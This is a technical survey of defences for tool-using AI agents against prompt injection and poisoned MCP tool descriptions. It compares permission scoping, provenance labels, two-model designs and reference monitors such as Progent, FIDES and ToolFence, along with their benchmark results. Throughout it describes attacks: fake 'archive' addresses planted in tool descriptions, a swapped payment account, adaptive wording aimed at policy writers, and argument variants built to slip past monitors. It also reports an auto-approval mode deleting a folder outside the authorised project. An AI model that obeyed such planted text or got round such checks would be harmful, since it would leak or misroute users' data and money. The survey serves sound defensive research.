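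Many agents run without this protection. *Harness Engineering* (2026) found in July that OpenAI's Codex had extensive operating-system sandboxing, that Claude Code users had to turn sandboxing on, and that another coding agent, OpenCode, had none. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents do not run a sandbox.

Checks on a model's tool calls can't stop a malicious tool server that runs directly on the user's computer, because the server can read the user's files without any tool call. Claude Cowork, for example, uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, to run the commands its model writes. But Anthropic moved local MCP servers outside the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software the user has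 chosen to install.

### Permissions for the unit converter

Applying least privilege to the four tools in the running example gives this table:

| Tool | Effect | The host permits a call only if |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Read | The path leads to the user's notes.txt |
| `convert_units` | Convert | `amount` is a finite number, and `from` and `to` are on the operator's list of units |
| Send mail | Send | Ana's address is the only recipient, with no copies and no attachments |
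| Read mail | None granted | Never |

The host also rejects any tool or argument not in the table. It creates these permissions from the user's request before it loads the stranger's description, and takes Ana's address from the user's address book. The operator classifies each tool's effects because the server's annotations could be false.

The attacker can still persuade the model to propose any of the following calls, but the host will refuse them:

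| Proposed call | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|
| Mail the notes to an "archive" address | The recipient is not Ana |
| Mail Ana with a hidden copy to the attacker | The rule permits no copies |
| Attach a file to the mail to Ana | The rule permits no attachments |
| Read a private key or a file of passwords | The path does not lead to notes.txt |
| Search the user's mail | The task has no permission to read mail |
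| Send the text of the notes to the converter as a unit | The text is not on the list of units |
| Call a logging tool that the stranger adds later | The tool is not in the table |

The converter's schema requires only that `from` and `to` be text, so on its own it would have accepted the text of the notes as a unit. The list of units prevents this. A limit of one message to Ana would also be useful, but φ takes only the current call's arguments as input, so the host would have to count messages separately.

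If the user later asks to include Ben, the host can add Ben's address after the user confirms it. The host should rarely ask for such confirmation. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

The table does not control the content of the message to Ana, so a compromised model can still misuse its permission to message her. *AgentCap* (2026), another capability system for agents, also checks where a call's arguments came from, because an attacker may control the arguments of a permitted call.

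The host could narrow the permissions further by splitting the work between two sub-agents. The first would read notes.txt and call the converter, and the second would send the mail. Only the first would need the converter's description, and it would have no permission to send anything. The second would still receive the converted quantities, so the host should accept only numbers and units from the first.

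If the converter runs on the user's computer, its code needs a sandbox as well. Converting ounces to grams doesn't require the user's files or a network connection, so the sandbox can block both.

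## Tracking where arguments come from and where data may go

In the running example, the host can limit mail to Ana because the user named her in the request. Often, though, the assistant finds the right value only during the task. Suppose it also has a payment tool, and the user asks it to pay the electricity bill in bill.txt. The company's account number is in the file, so the host can't write it into the permission before the assistant starts work. If the permission covers payments to any account, a compromised model can use the payment tool to send the amount on the bill to the attacker.

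Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this within-tool hijacking in *ToolFence*. Their reference monitor of the same name checks each call's tool, effect, arguments and place in the task. They tested it with Llama 3.3 70B on attacks planted in tool outputs and stored memory. Attacks succeeded 45.4 percent of the time with no defence and 5.1 percent with ToolFence. Removing only the checks on sensitive arguments raised the rate to 24.0 percent. The share of tasks completed under attack barely moved, from 44.3 to 45.0 percent, so those checks interfered very little with the user's tasks.

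To tell the electricity company's account from the attacker's, the host has to know where each number came from.

### Integrity and confidentiality labels

A host can label every piece of data and update the labels as the agent works. An integrity label, or provenance label, records whether the data came from a trusted source (T) or an untrusted one (U). A confidentiality label records who may read the data.

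Narisetty and colleagues trace these labels to work by Dorothy Denning in 1976 and Biba in 1977. Denning arranged labels in an order, called a lattice, that lets a system work out the label of anything it computes from labelled data. Biba set out two rules for protecting data from improper changes. A program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to that level, and no program may change anything above its level. Under these rules, an agent's model that has read untrusted text may not authorise a consequential action such as a payment.

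Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the general rule for combining labels. If the agent derives z from x and y, then

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that respects both. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. For confidentiality, the label can be the set of permitted readers, and the join keeps only the readers in both sets. If Ana, Ben and the user may read one document, and Ana, Ben and Carla may read another, only Ana and Ben may read a summary of both.

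This tracking is crude for language models because the host can't reliably tell which words in the context influenced an output. The safe choice is to give the output the join of all the labels in the context, so a single untrusted email makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. Security researchers say that the email has tainted the context.

The host can now state its policy in terms of labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic rules. The trusted-action rule permits a consequential call only if the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted. The permitted-flow rule lets the agent send data only if every recipient may read it. Under the permitted-flow rule, an attacker can still hijack the model, but the hijacked agent could send a private document only to people who already had access to it.

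These labels track data that the agent passes along directly, but they miss information that an attacker can infer from the agent's choices. For example, a compromised agent could reveal a medical result by opening one harmless web page if the result was positive and another if it was negative. Costa and colleagues prove that their system can prevent direct leaks, a property known as explicit secrecy. They argue that preventing indirect leaks as well would rule out nearly every outwardly visible call after the agent had read a secret.

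### Signed tokens and trusted support in AgentCap

In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao combine capability scoping with a provenance check on individual arguments. For each call, the planner names a tool, its arguments and a purpose. A policy engine outside the model then issues a token for the call, but only if all seven of these conditions hold:

- The system has not locked the agent out for earlier suspicious behaviour.
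- The tool is in the catalogue.
- The sensitive arguments have acceptable provenance.
- The policy allows the tool for the stated purpose.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds any tokens that this one requires.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

A token is a signed capability that names the agent, action, resource, purpose and session, and sets an expiry time and a call limit. A gateway checks the signature and the limits before forwarding the call to the MCP server. A compromised model can't forge a token because it doesn't have the signing key. It can still supply a false purpose, so the provenance check has to catch a payment that otherwise looks legitimate.

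In Suresh and Gao's banking policy, a `send_money` token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must already hold a token for checking the balance. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Ben and gives his account number. The agent looks through recent transactions and finds an attacker's note telling it to use a different account number. The compromised planner proposes a payment to that account. The tool, purpose and prerequisite are all valid, but the policy marks the recipient as a sensitive argument and transaction notes as untrusted. Since the attacker's number appears only in the note, the policy engine refuses the call. A payment to Ben's number would pass even if that number also appeared in a note, because the user supplied it in the request. The provenance check covers only the recipient, so it would not stop the planner from paying Ben the wrong amount.

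Each refusal also lowers the agent's trust score. By default, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.56 after one refusal, and the third refusal locks the agent out. This limits how long an attacker can probe for gaps. But the banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so an attacker who provoked one refusal could apparently block the payment the user wanted.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, with 949 attacks, and on InjecAgent, with 1,054.

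| Benchmark and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentCap | Loss on tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

The losses are small in absolute terms, between three and seven tasks each, out of 97 attack-free tasks in AgentDojo and 51 in InjecAgent. Under attack, the defended agent's completion rate on AgentDojo stayed within about a percentage point of the undefended agent's. On InjecAgent, it fell from 74.10 to 62.24 percent with GPT-4o and from 72.96 to 65.37 percent with GPT-5.4. Each check takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

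These tests favoured AgentCap. The researchers fixed their policies beforehand, but they wrote them from the benchmarks' tool and task descriptions and, for InjecAgent, also used its list of which tool each task legitimately needs. A company writing a policy for requests it hasn't seen would probably leave more gaps or block more legitimate work. Each result also comes from a single run against fixed attacks. An attacker who knew the policy could look for arguments it leaves unprotected. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o succeeded through such arguments.

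### One model plans and another reads

AgentCap's planner still reads untrusted text, so an attacker can influence which permitted calls it proposes. A stricter design keeps that text away from the planner. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

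One of their six patterns uses two models, an idea they credit to a 2023 proposal by software developer Simon Willison. One model, the planner, can call tools but never sees untrusted data, which a second, quarantined model reads without access to any tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the planner can use by name without seeing their contents. If the user wants to send a reply to an address in a long document, the quarantined model finds the address and the code stores it. The planner then requests that the reply be sent to that variable, and the code fills in the address when it calls the email tool.

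An attacker who wrote part of the document can't change the plan, but may still get a false address into the variable. The two-model pattern therefore works better with labels. Costa and colleagues combine them in FIDES, which can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body. (Narisetty and colleagues place CaMeL, which tags each value with its source and permitted readers, in the same family.)

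FIDES hides a tool result in a variable only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive, so the planner can still see trusted results. When the planner needs something from a hidden result, it can pass the variable on unread, query the quarantined model about it, or open the variable and accept the more restrictive label. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of three new emails contains a meeting request. The quarantined model answers only yes or no, which gives an attacker one bit of influence over the plan. The attacker can fake a meeting request but can't turn the task into a bank transfer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool unread.

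In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either planner. The checks therefore provided the guarantee, and the hidden variables mainly let the agent do more useful work under it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
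|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The middle row shows how much is lost when the context becomes tainted, because the host refuses consequential calls after the planner reads something untrusted. Travel is an exception because the policy permits many travel tools in a tainted context as long as no private data leaves. FIDES did worse on travel partly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that is also now old, FIDES's completion rate on travel rose from 41 to 68 percent.

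Even a better model can't complete every task under FIDES. In about 43 percent of the banking and Slack tasks, the right next step depends on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a file. FIDES is designed to block many of these tasks. Limiting the types of answers might let the agent complete some of them, but Costa and colleagues left that feature out of the experiment.

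### Rules against dangerous combinations

Labels work only if someone assigns one to every source. A simpler kind of rule is based on what the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. He argued that MCP makes this combination likely because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A single server can also supply all three. An agent using GitHub's MCP server could read public issues filed by anyone, read private repositories and publish their contents in a pull request.

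Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of the three properties in any session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta's version of the third property also covers changing the state of a system, so the rule addresses damage as well as theft.

AgentCap can enforce rules of this kind by refusing a token that would complete a forbidden combination in the same session. It also includes a program that checks a policy before use. For a customer-service agent with eight capabilities, the program checked all 28 pairs and found that six were forbidden and that none of the allowed pairs combined sensitive data with outside communication. It also found that the agent could never delete a customer's record, because the prerequisite rule required a capability that the combination rule excluded.

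Under a strict reading of Meta's rule, an agent has taken in untrusted content once it loads a stranger's description of the unit converter, before the user types anything. It could then have either access to private data or a way to send messages, but the user's request needs both. Labels are more flexible because they let the system block one transfer and allow the rest of the task.

### The trouble with labelling a tool description

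Labels alone can't solve the problem, because neither label suits a tool description written by a stranger. This conclusion comes from reasoning about how the systems work, and none of the experiments on FIDES tested it.

The host has to choose the label itself, since MCP descriptions are free text with no machine-readable security information, as Shaikh and Montaruli point out. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, everything the planning model writes receives the label

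ℓ_output = ℓ_conversation ⊔ ℓ_descriptions

If the converter's description is untrusted, then ℓ_output is untrusted at every step, so the trusted-action rule would refuse the mail to Ana even though the user asked for it. In the tests of the ordinary planner with checks, the context became tainted only when the agent read something untrusted, and completion still fell to 37.5 percent in banking and 20.0 percent in Slack. An untrusted description taints the context before the first call, so actions that the agent used to complete before reading anything untrusted would fail too. Hiding tool outputs in variables would no longer help, because the context would already be untrusted. The agent could do little beyond reading files and sending data to people already entitled to it.

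More detailed labels have the same problem. Even if a host recorded who may have written each piece of data, instead of just T or U, the stranger would count as a possible author of every call, including the mail to Ana, because the planner reads the converter's description before each one.

Costa and colleagues, by contrast, assume that tool descriptions are trusted. Suppose the converter's description falsely states that all mail must go to an archive address. The planner copies the address into its call. The address counts as trusted because everything in the context does, so the host sends the mail. The security proof is still correct, but its assumption that tool descriptions are trusted is false in this case. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that tool poisoning is outside the scope of FIDES, CaMeL and their own agent.

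The trusted label can also weaken the protection of private data. In Kolluri and colleagues' policy, a call that sends data may satisfy either the trusted-action rule or the permitted-flow rule, so that a user can deliberately share a document with someone new. If a poisoned description had a trusted label, a call it prompted would satisfy the trusted-action rule and could send notes.txt to anyone. If the host required both rules, the notes could go only to permitted readers, but the user would have to make Ana a permitted reader before the agent could write to her.

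*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that servers sign their tool definitions and that hosts label each tool's responses with the server they came from. A signature proves who published a description and that nobody has altered it since, but a malicious publisher can sign a description that contains an injection.

### Ways around the labelling problem

The most direct solution is for the operator to write the descriptions, which makes the trusted label accurate. FIDES could then work as designed, with the converter's output labelled untrusted. As described earlier, the drawback is that the agent can't use a tool until someone has written its description.

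Fixing the plan in advance gives only partial protection. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of calls before it reads any untrusted data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then write to the boss's address. An attacker's calendar entry can alter the text of the message but can't add a call. However, the planner needs the tool descriptions to make its plan, so a poisoned description can influence the plan.

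A host could extend the two-model pattern to cover this. The planner would see one line from the operator saying that the tool converts units. A quarantined model would read the stranger's full description and fill in the arguments, which the host would send only to the converter. The stranger could then spoil the conversion but not choose who receives the mail. Besides the description, the quarantined model should see only the quantities to convert, since anything else it read could end up in the converter's arguments. The operator would still have to write a line for each tool, and none of the studies discussed here tested this design.

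ToolFence allows an untrusted description to influence the planner but requires sensitive arguments to have an approved source. The host keeps two catalogues. The planner reads one, which may contain descriptions written by strangers. A separate model writes the permissions from the user's request and the other catalogue, a reviewed list of tools, parameters and effects. For the electricity bill, the permission could require an account number that the agent read from bill.txt, so a number that appeared only in a tool description would be rejected.

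Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on 150 cases from MCPTox, where the attack is in the tool description. It reduced attack success from 38.1 to 6.1 percent with Qwen3-max, and from 42.3 to 7.2 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by less than two percentage points on each model. These results are direct evidence that an agent can read poisoned descriptions and still be much safer. However, ToolFence's guarantee is weaker than the one FIDES offers when its assumptions hold. A poisoned description can still lead the planner to make permitted calls that the user doesn't need. ToolFence also lets another model approve missing permissions during a task, so some of its protection depends on that model's judgement.

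Checking the source of an argument also fails if the trusted source is wrong. If the attacker wrote bill.txt, the account number in it would pass the check. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user's own request gives the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. In a separate test with 285 unauthorised calls, ToolFence accepted five, all from that task. Narisetty and colleagues describe the same weakness in any system that trusts whatever the user types, because users sometimes paste in text from elsewhere.

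User confirmation is the remaining option. Kolluri and colleagues distinguish approving a call from endorsing data. Suppose an untrusted email lists ten jobs for the agent. The user could approve ten calls, or read the email once and endorse it, after which the host treats it as trusted. Endorsing a tool description would also take one decision, but it amounts to the review at installation described earlier, and a user who believes the claim about the archive address would endorse the attack.

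The alternative is to leave the description untrusted and ask for approval of each consequential call. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals agents needed across the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark, while FIDES, which asked only when a call broke the policy, needed 18.8. An untrusted description would probably remove most of that reduction, since no call could then satisfy the trusted-action rule.

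A host could show fewer confirmation prompts by asking the user only when a sensitive argument lacks trusted support. The mail to Ana would go out without a prompt. If the planner proposed the archive address, the host would stop and show the user that the address came from the unit converter's description.

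## Who writes the permissions, and what they have read

A reference monitor enforces whatever policy it receives. If the policy for the unit-converter task permits mail to the stranger's "archive" address, the host will approve the proposed call and send the notes. The protection therefore depends on who wrote the policy and whether the attacker's text could have influenced its author.

| Who writes the policy | What they have read | How a poisoned description could affect it |
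|---|---|---|
| A developer, in advance | Documentation of their choice | Only if the developer believes a false claim in it |
| A model given only the user's request | The request, perhaps with a list of file names | No direct route |
| A model that also reads tool descriptions | The request and the descriptions | From the first version of the policy |
| A model that updates the policy during the task | All of the above and the tools' outputs | From the first version and at each update |
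| The user, by answering prompts | Whatever the host displays | By leading the agent to make requests that look reasonable |

### Policies fixed before the agent starts

A developer can write rules before any task exists, such as a ban on attaching files from the folder that holds private keys. Someone who publishes a malicious tool later can't change those rules. But the developer can't know in advance that a particular email should go only to Ana, so rules that have to suit every task will allow more than a given task needs.

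A model can write a narrower policy if it reads the user's request first. CapScope's policy-writing model works this way and isn't given the contents of the project's files, so instructions in those files can't reach it. But it has to predict what the repair will involve, and wrong predictions caused the two failures that Bouras and colleagues traced to a missing write permission.

The three attacks that succeeded against CapScope all came through the instruction file `AGENTS.md` and depended on a later step, in which the orchestrator requests permissions for each sub-agent. If a request omits permissions that the sub-agent's role normally needs, such as running tests or writing source code, the host's own code adds them before comparing the request with the ceiling. An attacker who influences how the orchestrator describes a subtask may therefore gain a permission that the orchestrator never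 requested, even if the attacker had no influence over the ceiling.

Narrow policies also interfere more with longer tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *DRIFT*, using a system of the same name. Before the agent acts, DRIFT's planning model lists the tool calls the task should need and writes a checklist for their arguments. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, holding the agent to this plan cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 30.67 to 2.14 percent. It also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 63.55 to 43.22 percent. Completion fell only slightly for tasks that needed one or two calls, but sharply for those that needed three or more.

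DRIFT therefore allows departures from the plan. When the agent proposes an unplanned call, a model classifies the tool as one that reads data, changes data or acts on a third party. DRIFT approves unplanned reads automatically. For the other two classes, a model checks whether the call still serves the user's request, and if it does not, DRIFT prompts the user. Allowing departures raised completion to 58.48 percent, but attack success rose to 5.41 percent. A further component that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs lowered attack success to 1.35 percent and completion to 57.29 percent.

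The classifying model reads the tool's own description, so a malicious publisher can mislead it. If the publisher describes a tool as a simple lookup, DRIFT may class it as a read and approve an unplanned call to it, even if the tool's code sends its arguments elsewhere. The same rule would approve an unplanned call to open a file of passwords, because opening a file is correctly classed as a read.

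### How Progent writes and updates its rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model propose any change to the agent's permission policy, but ordinary software determines whether the change would give the agent new powers.

A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. In a simplified version of its notation, the rule for mailing Ana could be:

```
allow send_mail when { to == "ana@example.org" }
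```

Rules can also compare numbers, match text patterns or limit the length of a list. Progent checks each proposed call without using a model. It checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can try something else.

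A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool definitions. After each call, the model decides whether the result might justify an update. It decides without seeing the result, so an attacker's text in the result can't influence the decision. If it decides yes, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ the proposed replacement. Progent applies the new policy automatically only if

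A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, checks this condition. For each tool, it looks for arguments that P′ would accept and P would refuse. If there are none, the update is a narrowing. If there are any, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if the new policy also removes many old permissions.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes an expansion that adds the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model can restrict messages to that name, and Progent applies this narrowing at once. If one of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward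 the whole inbox to an attacker, the model may be fooled into proposing permission for that, but the solver will classify the proposal as an expansion.

Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink. Shi, He and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. In their AgentDojo tests, only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so a user would have few requests to answer. But if the user approves an expansion by mistake, it becomes the new limit for later updates.

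The main tests did not measure this protection, because Shi, He and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion, to simulate a careless user. Even so, the success rate of attacks through tool outputs on GPT-4o fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. With updates turned off, the first policy alone reduced it to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but that test assumed a reviewer who knew a lot about security and would, for example, never allow payments to unrestricted recipients.

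On a second benchmark, the Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the policy-writing model allowed them. Handwritten rules, written with knowledge of which tools to trust, reduced the rate to zero.

### Two attacks on the policy writer

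Progent's design assumes that the policy-writing model reads only trusted content, including the tool definitions, when it produces the first policy. If an attacker falsely writes in the converter's description that every conversion must begin with an email to an archive address, the model may treat that email as part of the task and permit it. The solver can't catch this, because it has no earlier policy to compare with the first. Monotonic confinement would still hold, but the policy it started from would already allow email to the attacker's address.

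Two teams published relevant tests in June 2026. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent through tool outputs, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Their adaptive attack described the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step to get the policy writer to add permission for it. Shi and colleagues, who developed Tool-Guard, poisoned about 40 percent of the tool descriptions given to a GPT-4o agent. They also added text designed to mislead the policy writers in Progent and DRIFT.

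| | Narisetty and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the attacker's text | Tool outputs | Tool descriptions |
| Agent's model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
| User tasks from AgentDojo | 24, each with several attacks, in three runs | 97 |
| Attack success, no defence | 25.8% | 31.96% |
| Attack success, Progent | 4.2% with a standard attack, 2.6% with the adaptive one | 19.59% |
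| Tasks completed under attack, no defence | 45.2% | 48.45% |
| Tasks completed under attack, Progent | 27.1% with the standard attack, 25.8% with the adaptive one | 13.40% |

In the first test, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording the instruction as a routine step made it less forceful, so the agent followed it less often. The low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tried only one adaptive template, without automated optimisation, and every attack on the office tasks failed against the small model even with no defence. On Slack tasks, where the undefended agent was most vulnerable, Progent reduced attack success from 58.3 to 10.8 percent, but it also reduced task completion from 47.5 to 20.8 percent. The defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. All four researchers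 work for LaunchSafe, which bases its agent-security products on this type of defence and so benefits from a finding that the defence works.

The second test gave the attacker access to text that the policy writer reads before producing the first policy. Attacks succeeded in 19 of the 97 tasks with Progent, compared with 31 without it. Of those 19, 15 were among the 20 travel tasks. The agent completed only 13 tasks under attack, so Progent also blocked much of the user's work. With DRIFT, attacks succeeded in 24 tasks, compared with 20 when it was off. That difference is too small to show that DRIFT made the agent less safe, but there is no sign that it helped. Its component for removing malicious instructions examines tool outputs, not tool descriptions.

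A simple warning did about as well as Progent. When Shi and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the model to focus on each tool's core function and ignore possible injected messages, attack success fell from 42.27 to 19.59 percent. The agent still completed 64.95 percent of tasks under attack. Repeating the user's request after every tool call did not help; attack success rose from 39.18 to 43.30 percent.

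The two teams used different models, so their results alone can't show how much the location of the attacker's text matters. The developers' own tests are a closer comparison because they also used GPT-4o on AgentDojo. When the attack came through tool outputs, Progent reduced the attack's success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and DRIFT reduced it from 51.68 to 1.66 percent. Progent's developers also tried three adaptive attacks through outputs, which raised the rate only slightly. Access to the descriptions therefore probably explains much of the difference, although the attack texts and scoring also varied. Shi and colleagues had a reason to find weaknesses in existing defences because they were presenting a new one, but two of them had also helped develop DRIFT, one of the defences they tested.

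A host could block this route by giving the policy writer a reviewed catalogue of tools, as ToolFence does. Progent's rules and solver would work the same way with such a catalogue, and the planner could still read tool descriptions written by strangers. Neither team tested this setup.

### What users are asked to approve

Both Progent and CapScope can ask the user for a permission that the policy lacks. It helps that the user hasn't read the poisoned description, but the user usually sees only the call that the description led the model to propose. A request such as "Send mail to archive@example.org?" doesn't show that the address came from the description of a unit converter.

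Permission prompts can also offer choices that are too coarse. Many hosts offer "Allow once" and "Always allow" for a tool from an MCP server. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a salesperson who lets an agent search a folder for prices. After several prompts, the salesperson chooses "Always allow", and the agent can then search the whole home directory without asking. Some hosts limit this permission to one project, but while working on that project, the agent can still use the tool on files elsewhere without asking.

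People make these broad grants partly because they are tired of answering permission prompts. Of the 16 participants in a study by Li, Khabra and colleagues, only 3 said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always allow" just to make them go away.

The ConLeash system lets users grant narrower permanent permissions. When an agent wants to email a report, for example, the user can specify who may receive it and which files the agent may attach, which might be that file alone, its folder or a larger part of the project. ConLeash records where a call's data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what kind of effect the call has. It allows a later call without asking only if all four properties fall within an earlier approval. Users can also set absolute limits in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside a project to other people. A model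 translates these limits into rules that no later approval can override.

In the study, participants chose a permanent grant in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3 percent with the usual buttons. Each permanent grant with ConLeash had a limit, and the system prompted the user again when the agent went past it. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. The system correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits participants wrote, and the other three were too vague to translate.

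Li, Khabra and colleagues also replayed 50 work sessions from six software developers. Of the 1,435 tool calls in those sessions, they counted 291 that went beyond what the user had earlier approved.

| Approval method | Calls caught, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a tool or a whole server | 0 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model judges the risk | 6 |
| ConLeash | 278 |

The first result follows from the method, because "Always allow" never asks again. The comparison also favours ConLeash, since the researchers used its definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted. Auto mode is instead meant to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves. In one case the user had authorised work in only one project, but auto mode approved deleting a folder in another because it treats local file operations as safe. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless, and none of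 these sessions included a poisoned tool.

ConLeash's design assumes that servers are not malicious. A model determines the four properties of a call partly by reading the tool's specification, which the server supplies. If the stranger's description led the model to classify a tool as only reading local files, a call that sent notes.txt to the stranger could appear to be covered by an earlier approval for reading, and the user would then see no prompt. As with Progent, an operator could avoid this by classifying the tools in advance.

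### Permissions granted to a whole server

Many tools also require a login. When the user connects a mail server to an agent, the mail provider asks whether that server may use the account, and the server keeps the resulting credentials. This decision covers the server's access to the account and is made before the task exists, so it can't determine whether a particular message should go to Ana or to the archive address.

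A server may not check who is using the login. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, distinguish three common designs. Some servers don't check authorisation. Others check it once, store the result and accept every later call, whoever makes it. A smaller number tie the authorisation to the caller and ask again when the caller changes. The researchers analysed 6,137 MCP servers, mainly by tracing whether their code checks authorisation before a sensitive operation, and found that 2,846 (46.4 percent) were insecure because authorisation was missing, stored or reused. Many did not check permissions separately for each tool, so access to a harmless tool could also give access to a sensitive one.

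This lets other programs bypass the host's policy. If the user has logged in to a mail server of the second kind, another program that can reach the server, on the same computer or over the network, can send mail from the user's account without stealing a password. The host's rule about Ana doesn't apply because the call doesn't pass through the host. Huang, Dai and colleagues also examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found that 8 had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

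Tying the login to the caller would stop the other program but not a compromised model, because the model's calls come from the host that the user authorised.

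## What a compromised model can still do within its permissions

If a compromised model proposes a call that the policy allows, the host executes it. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tried to measure how much harm such calls can still do. They wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 tools. Some tools read mail, files and databases, while others send mail, run commands or change the settings of industrial equipment. The attacker's text is in something the agent reads during the task. A separate program, independent of the defence under test, checks whether each executed call went beyond the user's request.

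### A simulated model that always obeys

In the harshest simulation, the model always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in the researchers' library. It also varies the arguments to get past checks, for example with a file path that leads outside a permitted folder or a web address that resembles a permitted one. The researchers tested four reference monitors against it. A tool allowlist checks only whether the task may use the tool. Two others also check arguments, but only one is hardened against disguised values. The strictest monitor uses capabilities written for the task, plus a data-flow rule that restricts where confidential data may go.

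| Monitor | Attack variants admitted, out of 33 | Episodes with any unauthorised effect | Episodes with a severe effect | Mean harm, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | 27 | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Task-bound capabilities and data-flow rule | 1 | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |

An episode's harm score is the severity of its worst action. Writing a file scores 3, sending mail 5, changing equipment settings 9 and sending out confidential data 10. Actions that score at least 8 count as severe.

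Simple argument checks stopped nine of the 27 attack variants that the allowlist let through, but the attacker succeeded just as often because an attack needs only one accepted variant. The strictest monitor failed in 23 percent of episodes, which corresponds to 3 of the 13 tasks. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, the remaining attacks put bad content into permitted actions, such as a false statement in a report or a phishing link in an email, and further argument checks would not stop them.

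The monitors and attack variants are working code, so the count of admitted variants is a measurement, but the other columns rest on an assumption about the model. The strictest monitor also does well partly because its policy permits exactly the actions that the judging program counts as authorised. A real policy would contain mistakes. When the researchers gave each rule a 20 percent chance of being missing, mean harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62. The severity score depends on the tool, not on what the agent writes with it, so a false report counts as 3 even if it hides a dangerous fault. The absence of severe actions therefore doesn't rule out serious consequences.

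Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated human review with no monitor behind it. The reviewer caught 90 percent of bad requests at first, but a smaller share after many requests. The compromised model kept submitting requests and achieved a severe effect in every episode. When the reviewer's catch rate stayed at 90 percent, the model still succeeded in 92.6 percent of episodes, because repeated requests eventually get past a reviewer who misses one in ten.

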